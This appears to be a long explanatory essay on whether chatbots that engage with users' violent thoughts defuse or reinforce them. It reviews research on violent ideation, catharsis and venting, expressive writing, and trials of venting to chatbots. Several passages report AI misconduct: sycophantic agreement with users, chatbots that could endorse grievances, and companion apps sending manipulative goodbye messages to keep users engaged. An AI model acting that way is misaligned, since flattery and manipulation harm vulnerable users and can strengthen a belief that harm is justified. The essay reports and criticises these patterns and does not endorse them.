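# Violent Thoughts in Conversation with AI: Does Engaging with Them Defuse or Reinforce Them?

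## Violent thoughts, violent acts and how a change in risk could be measured

Psychologists use the term violent ideation for thoughts, fantasies or wishes about harming another person, with or without any intention of acting on them. People confide such thoughts to friends, partners and therapists, and now also to chatbots. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote that users may express fear or anger, or talk about violence in ways that are fictional, political, personal or potentially dangerous. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found 82 messages in which users discussed violent thoughts about other people. *DelusionEval* (2026), citing press reports, notes that some intensive conversations with chatbots have preceded actual violence, though the order of events does not establish that the conversations caused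 it.

A conversational partner that goes along with talk of violence could raise or lower the risk that the person acts. The catharsis hypothesis is that expressing anger or aggression uses it up and so lowers later aggression. If that is right, a chatbot that listens and agrees does some good, and one that changes the subject leaves the person alone with the thought. The rival view is that talking rehearses the act. On this view, each retelling makes the grievance more vivid and the harm easier to picture, and a partner who agrees adds approval.

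### Terms, and how a chatbot learns to reply

Intent is a decision, firm or wavering, to carry out the harm. A person can have violent fantasies for years without intent. Researchers differ on where ideation stops. *Psychometric properties of an Arabic translation*, a study of a questionnaire on violent thoughts, excludes threats and plans from ideation, while the HCR-20, a clinicians' checklist for judging the risk of violence, puts thoughts, plans and urges under a single item.

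An accommodating reply accepts the speaker's account of events and goes along with it. It may validate a feeling, which means acknowledging that the feeling is real and understandable without approving the belief or act attached to it ("anyone would be hurt by that"). It may also endorse the harm or the belief that justifies it, which means approving of it ("he has it coming"). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or side with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. US states demanded in 2025 that AI companies guard against it, according to *DelusionEval*. Engagement optimisation means training or designing a product so that people use it more often, for longer or more willingly.

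A chatbot learns to reply in two broad stages, which OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) calls pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, engineers run an enormous amount of text through a neural network and adjust its internal settings until it predicts the next fragment of text well. The resulting model can continue almost any document, whether a threat or a letter of condolence. Post-training then teaches it to hold a conversation. People write example answers for it to imitate. Then human raters or other AI models compare several replies to the same message, and further training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot will tend to agree. Developers can also use post-training to address a known weakness, as OpenAI did when it worked with mental health experts to make ChatGPT better at recognising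 distress.

### How common violent thoughts are

The psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets published the first well-known figures in a 1993 paper, *Homicidal Fantasies*. They asked American undergraduates whether they had ever fantasized about killing someone, and then asked about their most recent fantasy. In the first of their two studies, 73% of the men and 66% of the women said yes; in the second, 79% and 58% did. The men's fantasies were longer, more detailed and more often about strangers or colleagues. A sense of personal threat was the most common trigger.

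Later surveys of students have produced similar numbers. *The association of polyvictimization with violent ideations in late adolescence* (Eisner, Averdijk and colleagues, 2021) puts the lifetime share at around 50 to 80%. The psychologist David Buss found higher figures, 91% of men and 84% of women, in a study of 5,000 people described in the University of Texas at Austin's *Human nature mating motives may lead to murder book theorizes* (2005). His respondents included 375 murderers, so they were not a representative sample of the public.

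These figures cover people's whole lives, and the share is lower for shorter periods. The best data on recent thoughts come from Zurich, where researchers have followed children who started primary school in 2004. At 17 and 20, the participants filled in a 12-item scale on how often in the past month they had thought about acts such as beating up someone repulsive or killing someone who had humiliated them. About 60% reported at least one such thought at 17, and about 40% did at 20. According to the University of Cambridge, 25% of boys and 13% of girls at 17 had thought about killing someone they knew. At 20, the figures were 14% and 5.5%.

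The Zurich data also show that violent fantasies were more common among young people who had been mistreated in more ways. Among 17-year-old boys who reported no mistreatment in the past year, the estimated probability of a violent fantasy in the past month was 56%. It was 85% for boys who reported five kinds of mistreatment and 97% for those who reported ten. For girls, the figures were 23%, 59% and 73%. Money troubles and parental separation made no significant difference. A young person who says they want to hurt someone is therefore quite likely to have been hurt, and a listener who assumes the whole story is made up will often be wrong.

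The share is much smaller when the question is more demanding. In 2025, Brian Hicks and Mark Ilgen of the University of Michigan asked 7,034 American adults whether they had seriously thought about shooting another person. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers 1 June 2026* (2026) reports that 3.3% had done so in the past year and 7.3% in their lifetime. These figures must be lower than those in the student surveys partly because the question said "seriously" and partly because it covered only one method. Gavin's *Thoughts don't kill people* reports that, of those who had had the thought, 21% had told someone about it and 8% had taken a firearm to a specific place where they might carry out a shooting. Nationally, that 8% would be about one and a half million adults. Misread questions and careless ticking can easily distort a figure based on so few people, but even with that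 caution, not every such statement can be treated as idle.

Very few of these people appear in a clinician's notes. *Refractory Homicidal Ideation in a Young Adult Male* cites a large sample of visits to American emergency departments in which the prevalence of homicidal ideation was 0.25%.

### How far thoughts predict acts

The most direct evidence comes from the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, which followed psychiatric patients after their discharge from hospitals in three American cities. Thomas Grisso and colleagues reported its findings on violent thoughts in 2000. Researchers asked 1,136 patients in hospital whether they had daydreams or thoughts about physically hurting other people. After discharge, the researchers interviewed the patients again, along with someone who knew each of them well, and searched arrest and hospital records. They defined violence as battery that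 caused injury, sexual assault, or any assault or threat made with a weapon in hand.

About a third of the patients reported violent thoughts, compared with 14% of a comparison sample of adults in the community. Grisso and colleagues found that the thoughts predicted violence within 20 weeks of discharge in some groups: patients with severe symptoms, patients with a substance-abuse diagnosis but no major mental disorder, non-white patients, and patients who kept reporting the thoughts after leaving hospital. The last group is the most relevant to a chatbot, which may hear from the same person many times.

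Even in this high-risk population, most people with violent thoughts may well have hurt nobody. In the MacArthur study, 18.7% of patients were violent in the first 20 weeks. Even if all of them had been among the third who reported violent thoughts, more than two in five of that third would not have been violent. The actual share was higher, because some of the violence came from patients who had reported no such thoughts. Violent acts were rarer still in a smaller American study, described in Columbia Psychiatry's *Screening Those at Risk of Psychosis May Help Prevent Violence*. Of 200 people at high risk of psychosis, 56 reported violent ideation at the start and eight committed violent acts over the next two years. Staff rightly stepped in in ten further cases where thoughts had developed into plans, so nobody can know how many of those ten people would have acted.

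Even when aggressive thoughts predict aggressive behaviour, it also remains unclear which influences the other. *Shaping aggressive personality in adolescence* measured aggressive thoughts, aggressive behaviour and self-control in the Zurich cohort at 15 and 17, and tested whether each one at 15 predicted the others at 17. Aggressive behaviour at 15 predicted aggressive thoughts at 17, but aggressive thoughts at 15 did not predict later aggressive behaviour. The researchers concluded that the thoughts are more likely a reaction to aggressive behaviour, or a product of the same causes, than a source of it.

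That is a real difficulty for the idea that thinking about violence breeds violence, but I would not call it decisive.

Measurements taken two years apart would show little trace of a thought that led to a blow within the same week. The cohort's questionnaire at age 15 also had only four items on aggressive thoughts. Eisner and colleagues put the reliability of those items at 0.57, where 1 is perfect, and a noisy measure tends to hide influence. The order looks different over shorter periods. *The role of self-regulatory control processes in understanding aggressive ideations and behaviors* sampled people's states repeatedly in daily life and found that anger came before aggressive thoughts, which came before verbal aggression.

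The kind of thought probably matters as well. *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts* separates intrusive thoughts from scripts, which are sequences of aggressive action that a person mentally rehearses. People who think violence is acceptable are more likely to rehearse such scripts and to behave aggressively. Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, cite studies in which rehearsal predicted violence among ordinary young people, psychiatric inpatients and convicted offenders. They add that persistent preoccupation with grievance and retaliation is common among murderers, terrorists and school shooters. A chatbot's designer needs to know how many people with the same preoccupation never act violently, but cannot learn this from research that starts with people who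 have killed.

### The ladder of outcomes

Researchers studying whether a conversation helps or harms have to choose which outcome to measure. The possible outcomes can be ordered from the easiest to observe to the one that matters most.

| Outcome | What researchers record | Usual delay after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Ratings of feeling better or worse | Minutes |
| Anger | Anger questionnaires, heart rate, blood pressure | Minutes to weeks |
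| Belief that harm is justified | Agreement with statements that excuse or call for violence | Minutes to months |
| Intent | Stated likelihood of acting, plans, preparations | Days to months |
| Act | The person's own report, informants, police and hospital records | Months to years |

Laboratory experiments often add a stand-in for the violent act, such as the chance to blast a stranger with unpleasant noise. Evaluations of chatbots often measure only what the program writes, not how it affects the people who read it. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80%.

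Many people reach one stage between violent thought and violent act but never reach the next. For *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, researchers asked 8,620 Americans to imagine a situation in which they thought force was justified to advance an important political objective. Even in that situation, fewer than 2% thought it very or extremely likely that they would shoot someone.

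A person's mood can improve while his belief that harm is justified grows stronger. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that a former colleague ruined his career, and the chatbot agrees that the colleague did it on purpose. He may end the conversation feeling understood and more certain that the colleague deserves to suffer. A mood questionnaire would record only the improvement. Mentally rehearsing violence can also be pleasant. Among 131 imprisoned offenders, those with longer histories of aggression were more likely to feel excited when they rehearsed aggressive scripts. Settling on a plan may also make a person calmer. Conversely, a reply that questions the man's story may annoy him but leave him less certain that revenge is fair.

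### Why studies rarely reach the act

A trial could measure violent acts directly by randomly assigning people to two versions of a chatbot and counting who becomes violent, but it would have to be very large because serious attacks are rare. Suppose we expect 1 in 10,000 people who voice violent thoughts to carry out a serious attack within a year. These numbers are only illustrative, but that rate, 10 per 100,000, is of the same order of magnitude as the worldwide murder rate of 6.1 per 100,000 in 2022. If one version of the chatbot halved the risk, a year-long trial with 100,000 people in each group would be expected to record about 10 attacks in one group and 5 in the other.

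Researchers conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the trial's power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when no difference exists (its significance level). The number of people needed in each arm is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the risks in the two arms, 1.96 is the constant for the 5% significance level and 0.84 the constant for 80% power. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00005, the squared term is about 7.85, the bracket about 0.00015 and the divisor 0.0000000025. The answer is about 470,000 people in each arm. The whole trial would enrol nearly a million people in order to compare some 47 attacks with some 24.

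Assuming a different effect size would not make the trial practical. Detecting a doubling of the risk would take fewer people, about 235,000 per arm, but detecting a reduction of a tenth would take about 15 million. The trial would be small enough to run only in a population with a far higher rate of violence. At the 18.7% rate seen among the MacArthur patients, about 210 people per arm would be enough to detect a halving. But an ethics committee would be very unlikely to let researchers assign recently discharged patients to a chatbot that agrees with their violent thoughts, and any staff who noticed a plan would have to intervene, as the Columbia staff did.

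AI companies have enough users for the larger trial, but they mostly don't know what users do after they log off. OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). Counts of worrying conversations or police referrals would be useful, but they would help measure the effect of a reply only if someone also traced later acts and compared users who had received different replies.

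Almost all the available evidence therefore concerns mood, anger and belief, with some on intent and some on laboratory stand-ins for aggression. Trials of these outcomes can be smaller than trials of violent acts, and researchers usually report their results as an effect size, written d or g. The effect size d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average, and g adds a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A trial needs about 63 people per group to detect a d of 0.5 and about 390 per group to detect a d of 0.2.

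In the Zurich cohort, Eisner and colleagues calculated that boys scored higher than girls on violent ideation, with a d of 0.53 at age 17, 0.51 at 20 and 0.27 at 24. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.53 would place about 70% of the boys above the average girl, with a great deal of overlap between the sexes. But scores for violent thoughts do not follow a bell curve, because many people score zero and a few score very high. The behaviour of those few matters most. The average can fall because many mildly angry people have calmed down, even if the highest scores stay the same or rise. In a trial of 400 people, one participant whose anger had turned into a plan would barely change d.

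## Deciding whether to let the person vent or write it out

When someone tells a chatbot that they want to hurt a colleague or a former partner, the first decision is whether to let them go on. People are commonly advised to let anger out, on the theory that it does damage if it stays inside. Chatbots repeat this advice. In a sample conversation in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a user mentions feeling a lot of anger, and an ordinary model asks what the person might need to do to "express and release" some of it. It suggests talking to someone, writing in a journal or doing something physical that releases tension. The evidence on these suggestions varies considerably. Researchers have tested the effects of hitting things for more than sixty years and of private writing for forty, but trials of venting to a modern chatbot are only a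 few years old.

### From Breuer and Freud to the hydraulic model

The hope that talking about violence might replace it goes back to *Studies on Hysteria* (1895), in which Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud brought the idea of catharsis, from the Greek for cleansing or purging, into psychotherapy. They argued that some patients fell ill because they had never discharged the emotion attached to a painful event. In a passage that Bushman quotes in *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), they wrote that an injured person gets full relief only from an adequate reaction, such as revenge. They added that words can take the place of the deed, so a patient can discharge the anger almost as well by describing the injury and feeling the anger again.

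Later writers simplified the idea into the hydraulic model, in which frustration produces anger, and anger builds up like pressure in a closed vessel until the person lets some of it out or explodes. The target hardly matters in this model. *How goal fulfillment decreases aggression* (Denzler, 2008) points out that, under such theories, people can release aggression against objects or against people who did nothing wrong. Hitting a pillow or venting to a chatbot should therefore relieve the pressure.

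### The punching-bag experiments

If the model is right, an angry person who does something aggressive but harmless should afterwards be less aggressive towards whoever caused the anger. R. H. Hornberger reported one of the first tests of this in 1959. An accomplice of the experimenter insulted the participants, and half of them then hammered nails for ten minutes. When the participants later had a chance to criticise the accomplice, those who had hammered nails were more hostile than the rest.

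Other experiments had similar results, and in 1973 the psychologist Albert Bandura called for a moratorium on catharsis theory and on venting in therapy. Russell Geen and Michael Quanty reviewed the research in 1977 and concluded that venting does not reduce aggression and, if anything, increases it. They found that expressing anger could calm the body, but only when people expressed it directly to the person who had provoked them and did not expect that person to retaliate. Venting at a substitute had no such effect. Someone who complains to a chatbot about his boss is venting at a substitute. To get the calming effect, he would have to confront his boss, which a chatbot's designer would not want to encourage.

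Bushman, Roy Baumeister and Angela Stack asked in 1999 whether catharsis might work for people who believe in it. Students wrote a short essay and got it back with an insulting evaluation, supposedly from another student. Those who had read a message in favour of venting were keener to hit a punching bag than those who had read a message against it. In a second study, students read one of the messages, hit the bag, then played a reaction-time game in which they could blast an opponent with noise. According to the University of Idaho's *"Blowing Off Steam" May Not Reduce Anger*, the punching lasted two minutes, and half of the students believed that their opponent was the person who insulted them. Students who had read the favourable message were more aggressive than those who had read the other one. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong adds that they chose louder and longer blasts than students who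 did not get to hit the bag. Believing in catharsis did not make it work, which is a reason for a chatbot not to recommend it.

Bushman's 2002 experiment is the best known of the series. He provoked 600 students, half of them men, with the same kind of insulting evaluation (the worst essay the supposed reader had ever seen) and randomly divided them into three groups of 200. One group hit a punching bag for as long as they liked while looking at a photograph of their supposed critic and thinking about that person. Another hit the bag while looking at a picture of an athlete and thinking about getting fit. The third sat quietly for two minutes, believing the experimenter was fixing a computer. Everyone rated their anger on 15 adjectives and played the noise game for 25 rounds.

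| Group | Anger (possible range 15 to 75) | Aggression (standardised noise score) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the bag, thought about the critic | 29.8 | 0.21 |
| Hit the bag, thought about fitness | 27.3 | 0.01 |
| Sat quietly | 26.3 | −0.21 |

The students who punched while thinking about the critic ended up angrier (d = 0.31) and more aggressive (d = 0.30) than those who sat quietly. These effects are small, but under the hydraulic model, punching should have reduced both anger and aggression. Punching didn't improve mood either, since ratings of positive feelings were almost identical in the three groups.

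This experiment does not quite show that hitting things makes you angrier, though people often cite it as proof. No group sat still and thought about the critic, so the harm could have come from the thinking, or from thinking and hitting together. The students who punched while thinking about fitness did not differ reliably from those who sat quietly, on either measure, even though they hit the bag more often than the students who were thinking about the critic (about 128 times against 112). This suggests that the harm came from the thoughts. If so, ten minutes of talking about a hated person could have the same effect without a punching bag. Psychologists use the term angry rumination for repeatedly going over a provocation, and one's anger about it, without resolving it.

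### What the 2024 meta-analysis tested

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on the catharsis hypothesis. This meta-analysis pools the results of 154 studies, with 10,189 participants, to compare activities that lower physical arousal with activities that raise it. In the table, a negative g means less anger, hostility or aggression.

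| Activity | g | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| All calming activities | −0.63 | 299 |
| Meditation | −1.55 | 38 |
| Mindfulness | −0.53 | 152 |
| Relaxation | −0.45 | 75 |
| Yoga | −0.41 | 28 |
| All arousing activities | −0.02 | 146 |
| Jogging | 0.71 | 17 |
| Aerobic exercise | −0.29 | 22 |
| Physical education classes | −0.30 | 13 |
| Ball sports | −0.36 | 7 |
| Punching or kicking an object | −0.13 | 7 |

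Calming activities had a medium-to-large average effect (95% confidence interval −0.82 to −0.43). They reduced aggression (−0.74), anger (−0.55) and hostility (−0.53). They worked about as well for people with a history of violence (−0.65) as for everyone else (−0.62). They also worked when a digital device delivered them (−0.40), which is an encouraging sign that a chatbot could help by offering to lead a breathing exercise.

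Two of the subgroup results are less encouraging. When researchers had deliberately provoked the participants, the benefit shrank to −0.22, and the confidence interval just reached zero. Kjærvik and Bushman nevertheless write in their discussion that lowering arousal worked even in provoked people. Only 18 results came from provoked participants, so a modest benefit is still quite possible. But those participants resemble a furious chatbot user more closely than the calm volunteers who supplied most of the data do. The effect also came almost entirely from self-reports (−0.68). When parents, teachers or partners rated the participants, it was −0.10 and not statistically significant. People who have just finished a meditation course may say they are less angry partly because they know the course was supposed to help.

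Arousing activities had an average effect of −0.02 on anger, but students became angrier after them (0.33) while other people became less angry (−0.18). The activities also tended to increase anger in laboratories and reduce it in everyday settings. *Effects of different types of physical exercise interventions on aggressive behavior*, a separate meta-analysis covering children and adolescents, pooled 12 studies of anger and found that exercise lowered it by 0.64 of a standard deviation, although results varied widely between studies. Going for a run is therefore not bad advice for everybody. Openly aggressive activities, such as hitting a bag, screaming into a pillow or smashing things in a rage room, averaged −0.03 across 31 results. That average suggests they are useless as a treatment for anger, but it doesn't show that venting makes people angrier. Kjærvik and Bushman also found signs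 of publication bias in the results on arousing activities.

Kjærvik and Bushman's review did not test talking to someone or writing. Their search terms included "vent", "express", "writ" and "journal", but they selected only studies of activities designed to raise or lower arousal, and their list of those activities includes neither. They left out cognitive behavioural therapy because earlier meta-analyses had already found that it reduces anger. In *It Might Be Time to Rethink How We Handle Anger*, Bushman says there is "not a shred of scientific evidence to support catharsis theory". That is a fair summary for hitting pillows and punching bags, but a conversation partner's answer can calm the speaker, stir them up or change what they believe about the event.

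### Why venting feels good and can still fail

The relief people feel after venting is real. Some of it comes from enjoyment. In Bushman's experiment, men rated their enjoyment of hitting the bag at 6.1 out of 10 and women at 5.0. Some of it comes from the passing of time. Anger usually fades within minutes if nothing renews it, and someone who spends those minutes shouting will credit the shouting. This can be misleading, since the students who sat quietly ended up the least angry.

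A 2001 study by Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips suggests that many people behave aggressively to improve their mood. The researchers persuaded some participants that venting is good for you and then insulted them. These participants retaliated more than others did, unless the researchers had first given them a pill and told them that it would freeze their mood for a while. With no prospect of feeling better, they had less reason to lash out. If aggression does make people feel better, the relief rewards the behaviour, and they are more likely to do it again.

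*Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies, with 3,341 people, of support after minor slights such as a rude remark. People feared negative judgement less when the support came from an AI than when it came from a human, and they felt better as a result. The difference could be larger for a person with a violent fantasy, who has more reason than most to fear judgement. However, the studies did not cover anything so serious, and they measured feelings only straight after the conversation.

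Two theories explain how venting can make someone feel better without making them any safer. Leonard Berkowitz's cognitive neoassociation theory describes memory as a network that links aggressive thoughts, angry feelings and urges to act. Activating one makes the others easier to activate. Venting keeps the network active, especially when the person pictures the offender. The other theory, by Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer, treats an emotion as bodily arousal plus the label a person gives it. Someone who shouts until he is exhausted uses up the arousal but keeps the label ("he humiliated me on purpose"), so the anger returns the next time he sees the man's name.

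Denzler's title suggests another possibility, that aggression falls when people achieve the goal behind it. If the goal is revenge, a conversation with a chatbot can't achieve it. But some angry people mainly want another person to acknowledge that they were wronged, and a conversation might give them that.

### The case for catharsis with insight

Many therapists think that the experiments didn't test catharsis as it is used in therapy. *Psychological Self-Help*, which defends some uses of catharsis, complains that researchers have counted almost any expression of emotion, or even watching one, as "catharsis" and then declared the whole idea harmful. It argues that hitting a bag while thinking about a rude stranger has little in common with therapy. A client in therapy returns to an important injury with someone they trust, puts the feelings into words, and then tries to understand what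 the event meant. Releasing emotion is one part of this process, and the therapist's task is to help the client continue to the other parts.

Some evidence supports this version. In 1995 Sandra Paivio and Leslie Greenberg reported a trial with 34 people who had lasting bad feelings towards someone important in their lives, often a parent. Half of them had 12 weeks of a therapy in which clients imagine the other person in an empty chair and tell that person everything, including their anger. The therapist then helps clients say what they had needed and either see the other person differently or hold that person responsible and let go. The other half attended an educational group on the same subject. The therapy clients improved considerably more, in both general distress and their feelings about the other person. The trial was small and did not measure violence.

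It is also hard to tell what the anger contributed. If the improvement came from seeing the event differently, a calm conversation might have achieved the same. Kjærvik and Bushman's figures fit that reading fairly well. Calming activities with a mental component reduced anger about twice as much as purely physical ones (−0.73 against −0.34), while adding a mental component to arousing activities made no difference. But in the arousing activities, that component was usually something like competitiveness or the discipline of a martial art rather than insight.

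Even at its strongest, the clinical case supports venting only when the person tells the story, with feeling, to somebody who will help them reach a different understanding of it. A chatbot that listens warmly and agrees lets them tell the story but does not help them understand it differently.

### Writing it out

Expressive writing means writing privately, usually over several short sessions, about the thoughts and feelings attached to an upsetting event. *Therapeutic Writing Interventions for Adults With Chronic Pain* traces the standard procedure to a 1986 study by James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall, who asked 46 students to write for 15 minutes on each of four consecutive evenings. One group wrote about trivial subjects. The other groups wrote about the most upsetting events of their lives. One described only the facts, another only their feelings, and a third both. Compared with the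 trivial-subject group, the students who covered both were in a worse mood and had higher blood pressure straight after writing, but made fewer visits to the student health centre over the next six months.

With only about a dozen students in each group, the result could easily have been a fluke, but it led to many more studies, which kept most of the procedure. Participants usually write about their deepest thoughts and feelings for 15 to 20 minutes on three or four days. They don't have to worry about spelling, and nobody comments on what they have written.

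Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 randomised trials found an average correlation of 0.075 between writing and better outcomes, equivalent to a d of about 0.15. At that size, roughly 56% of the people who wrote would do better than the average person who did not, where 50% would mean no effect. Trials with at least three sessions of at least 15 minutes tended to find larger effects than those with fewer or shorter sessions. Guo's 2023 meta-analysis of 31 trials with follow-up found a g of −0.12 for depression, anxiety and stress. Because the exercise costs almost nothing, researchers keep trying it in new settings. For example, *Feasibility, efficacy, and perceptions of an online writing intervention* (Maslej, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) piloted an online version with 53 psychiatric patients who had depression.

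Researchers have proposed several explanations for the small benefit. Pennebaker first suggested that hiding a painful experience is itself a strain, which writing relieves, an idea close to the catharsis hypothesis. He later put more weight on making sense of the event, because the people who benefited most tended to use more words about causes and insight as the days went on. Another explanation is exposure, in which people gradually react less strongly to a memory as they face it repeatedly in safety. These explanations have different implications for violent fantasies. If the benefit comes from making sense of the event, writing out the same fantasy every night in the same words should not help. If it comes from exposure, writing might make the fantasy less upsetting, which is welcome for someone horrified by the thought but worrying for someone half tempted by it.

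Most of the trials measured health or general distress, so the few that dealt with anger or revenge are more relevant here. In a 1998 study by Cheryl Rusting and Susan Nolen-Hoeksema, students read a story in which a professor treats a student unfairly and imagined themselves in a similar situation. Some then wrote for 20 minutes about themselves and their feelings, while others wrote about dull subjects such as the layout of the local post office. Those who wrote about their feelings ended up angrier. So writing about anger can increase it, just as punching a bag while picturing one's critic can, at least in a single session when anger is measured straight afterwards.

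The effect of writing depends on what the person is asked to write about. In a 2006 study, Michael McCullough, Lindsey Root and Adam Cohen asked 304 students to think of the most recent time someone had hurt or offended them, then randomly assigned them to one of three 20-minute writing tasks. One group described the worst features of the offence and how it had affected them. Another wrote about how they had benefited from it, such as by growing stronger or learning whom to trust. The rest wrote about something unrelated. The students who wrote about benefits became more forgiving, which on the researchers' scale included wanting revenge less. Describing the offence made students no more forgiving than writing about something unrelated.

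This is probably the most useful result in the writing research for a chatbot's designer. Writing a full and honest account of the injury, with nobody there to encourage hatred, did not reduce the students' wish for revenge, but writing about its benefits did. This is a form of reappraisal, which means changing how one interprets an event and thereby how one feels about it. The students' injuries were mostly ordinary, though. In the Zurich cohort, the young people with the most violent fantasies had often suffered several kinds of mistreatment, and asking someone to list the benefits of a beating would be cruel and useless.

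Expressing anger on paper can help if it is done constructively. In a 2008 study by Jennifer Graham and colleagues, half of 102 patients with chronic pain wrote letters expressing their anger constructively, and the other half wrote about their goals. Over nine weeks, the letter-writers gained more sense of control over their pain and became less depressed. Mood improved most among those who tried to find meaning in what had happened. What people do with the paper may matter too. In two small Japanese experiments published in 2024, Yuta Kanaya and Nobuyuki Kawai insulted students and asked them to write down their thoughts about it. Students who then threw away or shredded the paper returned almost to their original level of anger, while those who kept it stayed angrier. Writing to a chatbot that saves the conversation is closer to keeping the paper. But the researchers measured anger within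 minutes, so it is not clear that the effect lasts.

### Venting to a chatbot

Several trials from 2025 and 2026 have let people complain to a chatbot and measured how they felt. *AI as your ally* (Hu, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a journal. The 150 participants, all students in Singapore, used both, a week apart and in random order. According to Singapore Management University's own account, *When No One's Around to Listen*, the students described a frustrating experience with another person, either in a ten-minute chat with Snapchat's My AI or in a Word document. They reported less anger, frustration and fear after the chatbot than after the journal. Sadness and stress did not differ, and the students felt no less lonely and no better supported. Meilan Hu, who led the study, told Dolan (2024), in *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests*,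 that the study was too short to show any long-term benefits.

This is the most direct evidence that venting to a chatbot calms people, but it is weaker than it looks. The study had no condition in which students did not vent. If ten minutes of journaling about an annoying person makes students angrier, as 20 minutes of writing about their feelings did in Rusting and Nolen-Hoeksema's experiment, then a chatbot that also made them angrier, but by less, would still have done better than journaling. Chatting with a friendly program may also have simply distracted them from the person they were complaining about, which would make the chatbot more like Bushman's picture of the athlete than his picture of the critic.

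Heffner, Qin and colleagues also compared a chatbot with a journal in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), using twelve topics that ranged from gratitude to hurt feelings. The 334 people who talked to the chatbot were happier afterwards than the 193 who wrote in a journal, and the gap was widest for the unpleasant topics. However, the journal entries took about a minute and averaged 12 words. Researchers who study expressive writing would not expect 12 words on depression to help, and Pennebaker's students felt worse even after writing for 15 minutes.

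A chatbot loses most of its advantage over writing when the writing exercise is a good one. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 258 people with a relationship problem to either a chatbot acting as a couples therapist or a writing task of similar length. The writers first set down the facts of a recent disagreement, then described it from the point of view of a neutral third party who wanted the best for everyone. Both groups improved on 13 of 14 measures, and the gains were still there two weeks later. The groups did not differ on most measures, though the chatbot group did better on one pattern of communication between partners and the writing group had less distress about the problem overall. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement may have come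 simply with time. But if writing a few paragraphs from a neutral point of view can help as much as half an hour with a chatbot therapist, a chatbot does not have to keep an angry person talking in order to help.

The largest trial, and the one most clearly about anger, is *Managing Anger* (Li and Shih, 2026). In it, 1,208 American employees described, in at least 80 words, a recent incident at work that had made them angry, then chatted with GPT-4o for at least five rounds. Average anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10 on a scale from 1 to 7. In every group, the chatbot had instructions to help people reinterpret what had happened, for instance by considering that a colleague might have troubles of his own. In half of the groups, it also validated their feelings. Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, anger fell by 1.18 points with validation and by 0.92 without it, a difference of a little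 under 0.2 standard deviations.

These figures cannot be evidence for venting, because no group had a chatbot that only listened or agreed. Every group also had a chat, and people who have just written 80 words about an infuriating incident will usually be calmer half an hour later anyway. But an average of 4.10 is above the middle of the scale, so many participants were still fairly angry when they left.

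Li and Shih told some participants that the chatbot was a human expert called Emily Carter, and their anger fell more than that of people who knew it was an AI. But the study excluded 87 people who did not believe in Emily Carter and had no reason to exclude similar sceptics from the AI groups, which may have exaggerated the supposed human's advantage. *Emotional support through AI* (Hu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found no such gap. All 279 participants vented, as all of Li and Shih's had, either to an AI or to what they took for a person, and stress and loneliness fell about equally in both groups.

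The trials show that people usually feel better after complaining to a chatbot, at least for as long as the researchers kept measuring. None of the trials selected people for violent thoughts, and Vowels and colleagues excluded anyone who reported domestic violence. The trials also didn't test whether participants came away more convinced that the other person deserved to suffer.

### What a page does not do

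People who hope that venting to a chatbot will help often rely on the evidence for expressive writing, but the two activities differ in ways that could change the result. Someone writing alone gets no reply and has to supply the next thought. If expressive writing works by helping people make sense of events, that effort is part of what helps. A chatbot can remove the need for it by answering an angry person's two lines with an eloquent paragraph about betrayal. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), a study of AI help with gratitude writing, raises the same concern about programs that offer ideas and sentences, since reflecting may help people at least as much as the finished text does.

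Writing a violent thought down privately also avoids the risk that a listener will agree with it. Someone who writes that his brother deserves a beating can reread the sentence the next day, without anyone having endorsed it, and may think it sounds ridiculous. Heffner and colleagues found that their chatbot's tone followed the user's but was more positive in 90% of cases, and that on unpleasant topics users gradually moved towards the chatbot's tone. This is good as long as the chatbot stays more positive than the user. If people generally move towards their conversation partner's tone, a chatbot that matched a user's contempt for his brother could reinforce it.

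Chatbots also tend to ask for more detail. The instructions for Amanda, the couples chatbot, called for follow-up questions, at least 20 exchanges and no advice before the tenth exchange. That is sensible for a therapist exploring a marriage, but when the subject is a violent fantasy, each question invites the user to add to it. Some products also try to delay users who want to leave, which a notebook cannot do. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested how people react to the messages that companion apps send when a user says goodbye.

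Finally, expressive writing exercises have a time limit. Pennebaker and Beall's students wrote for an hour in total. Someone who complains to a chatbot for 20 minutes every evening reaches that amount on the third day, and after a month has spent ten hours on the grievance. No trial of expressive writing has tested the effect of ten hours. A chatbot could suggest a similarly limited exercise of 15 minutes of private writing on three or four days, ask the person to describe the quarrel as a fair-minded outsider would, and not offer to read the result. The drawback is that no one else would see if the grievance turned into a plan. A chatbot could detect this in conversation, although Amanda did not consistently recognise possible safety concerns even among people whom the researchers had already screened for risk.

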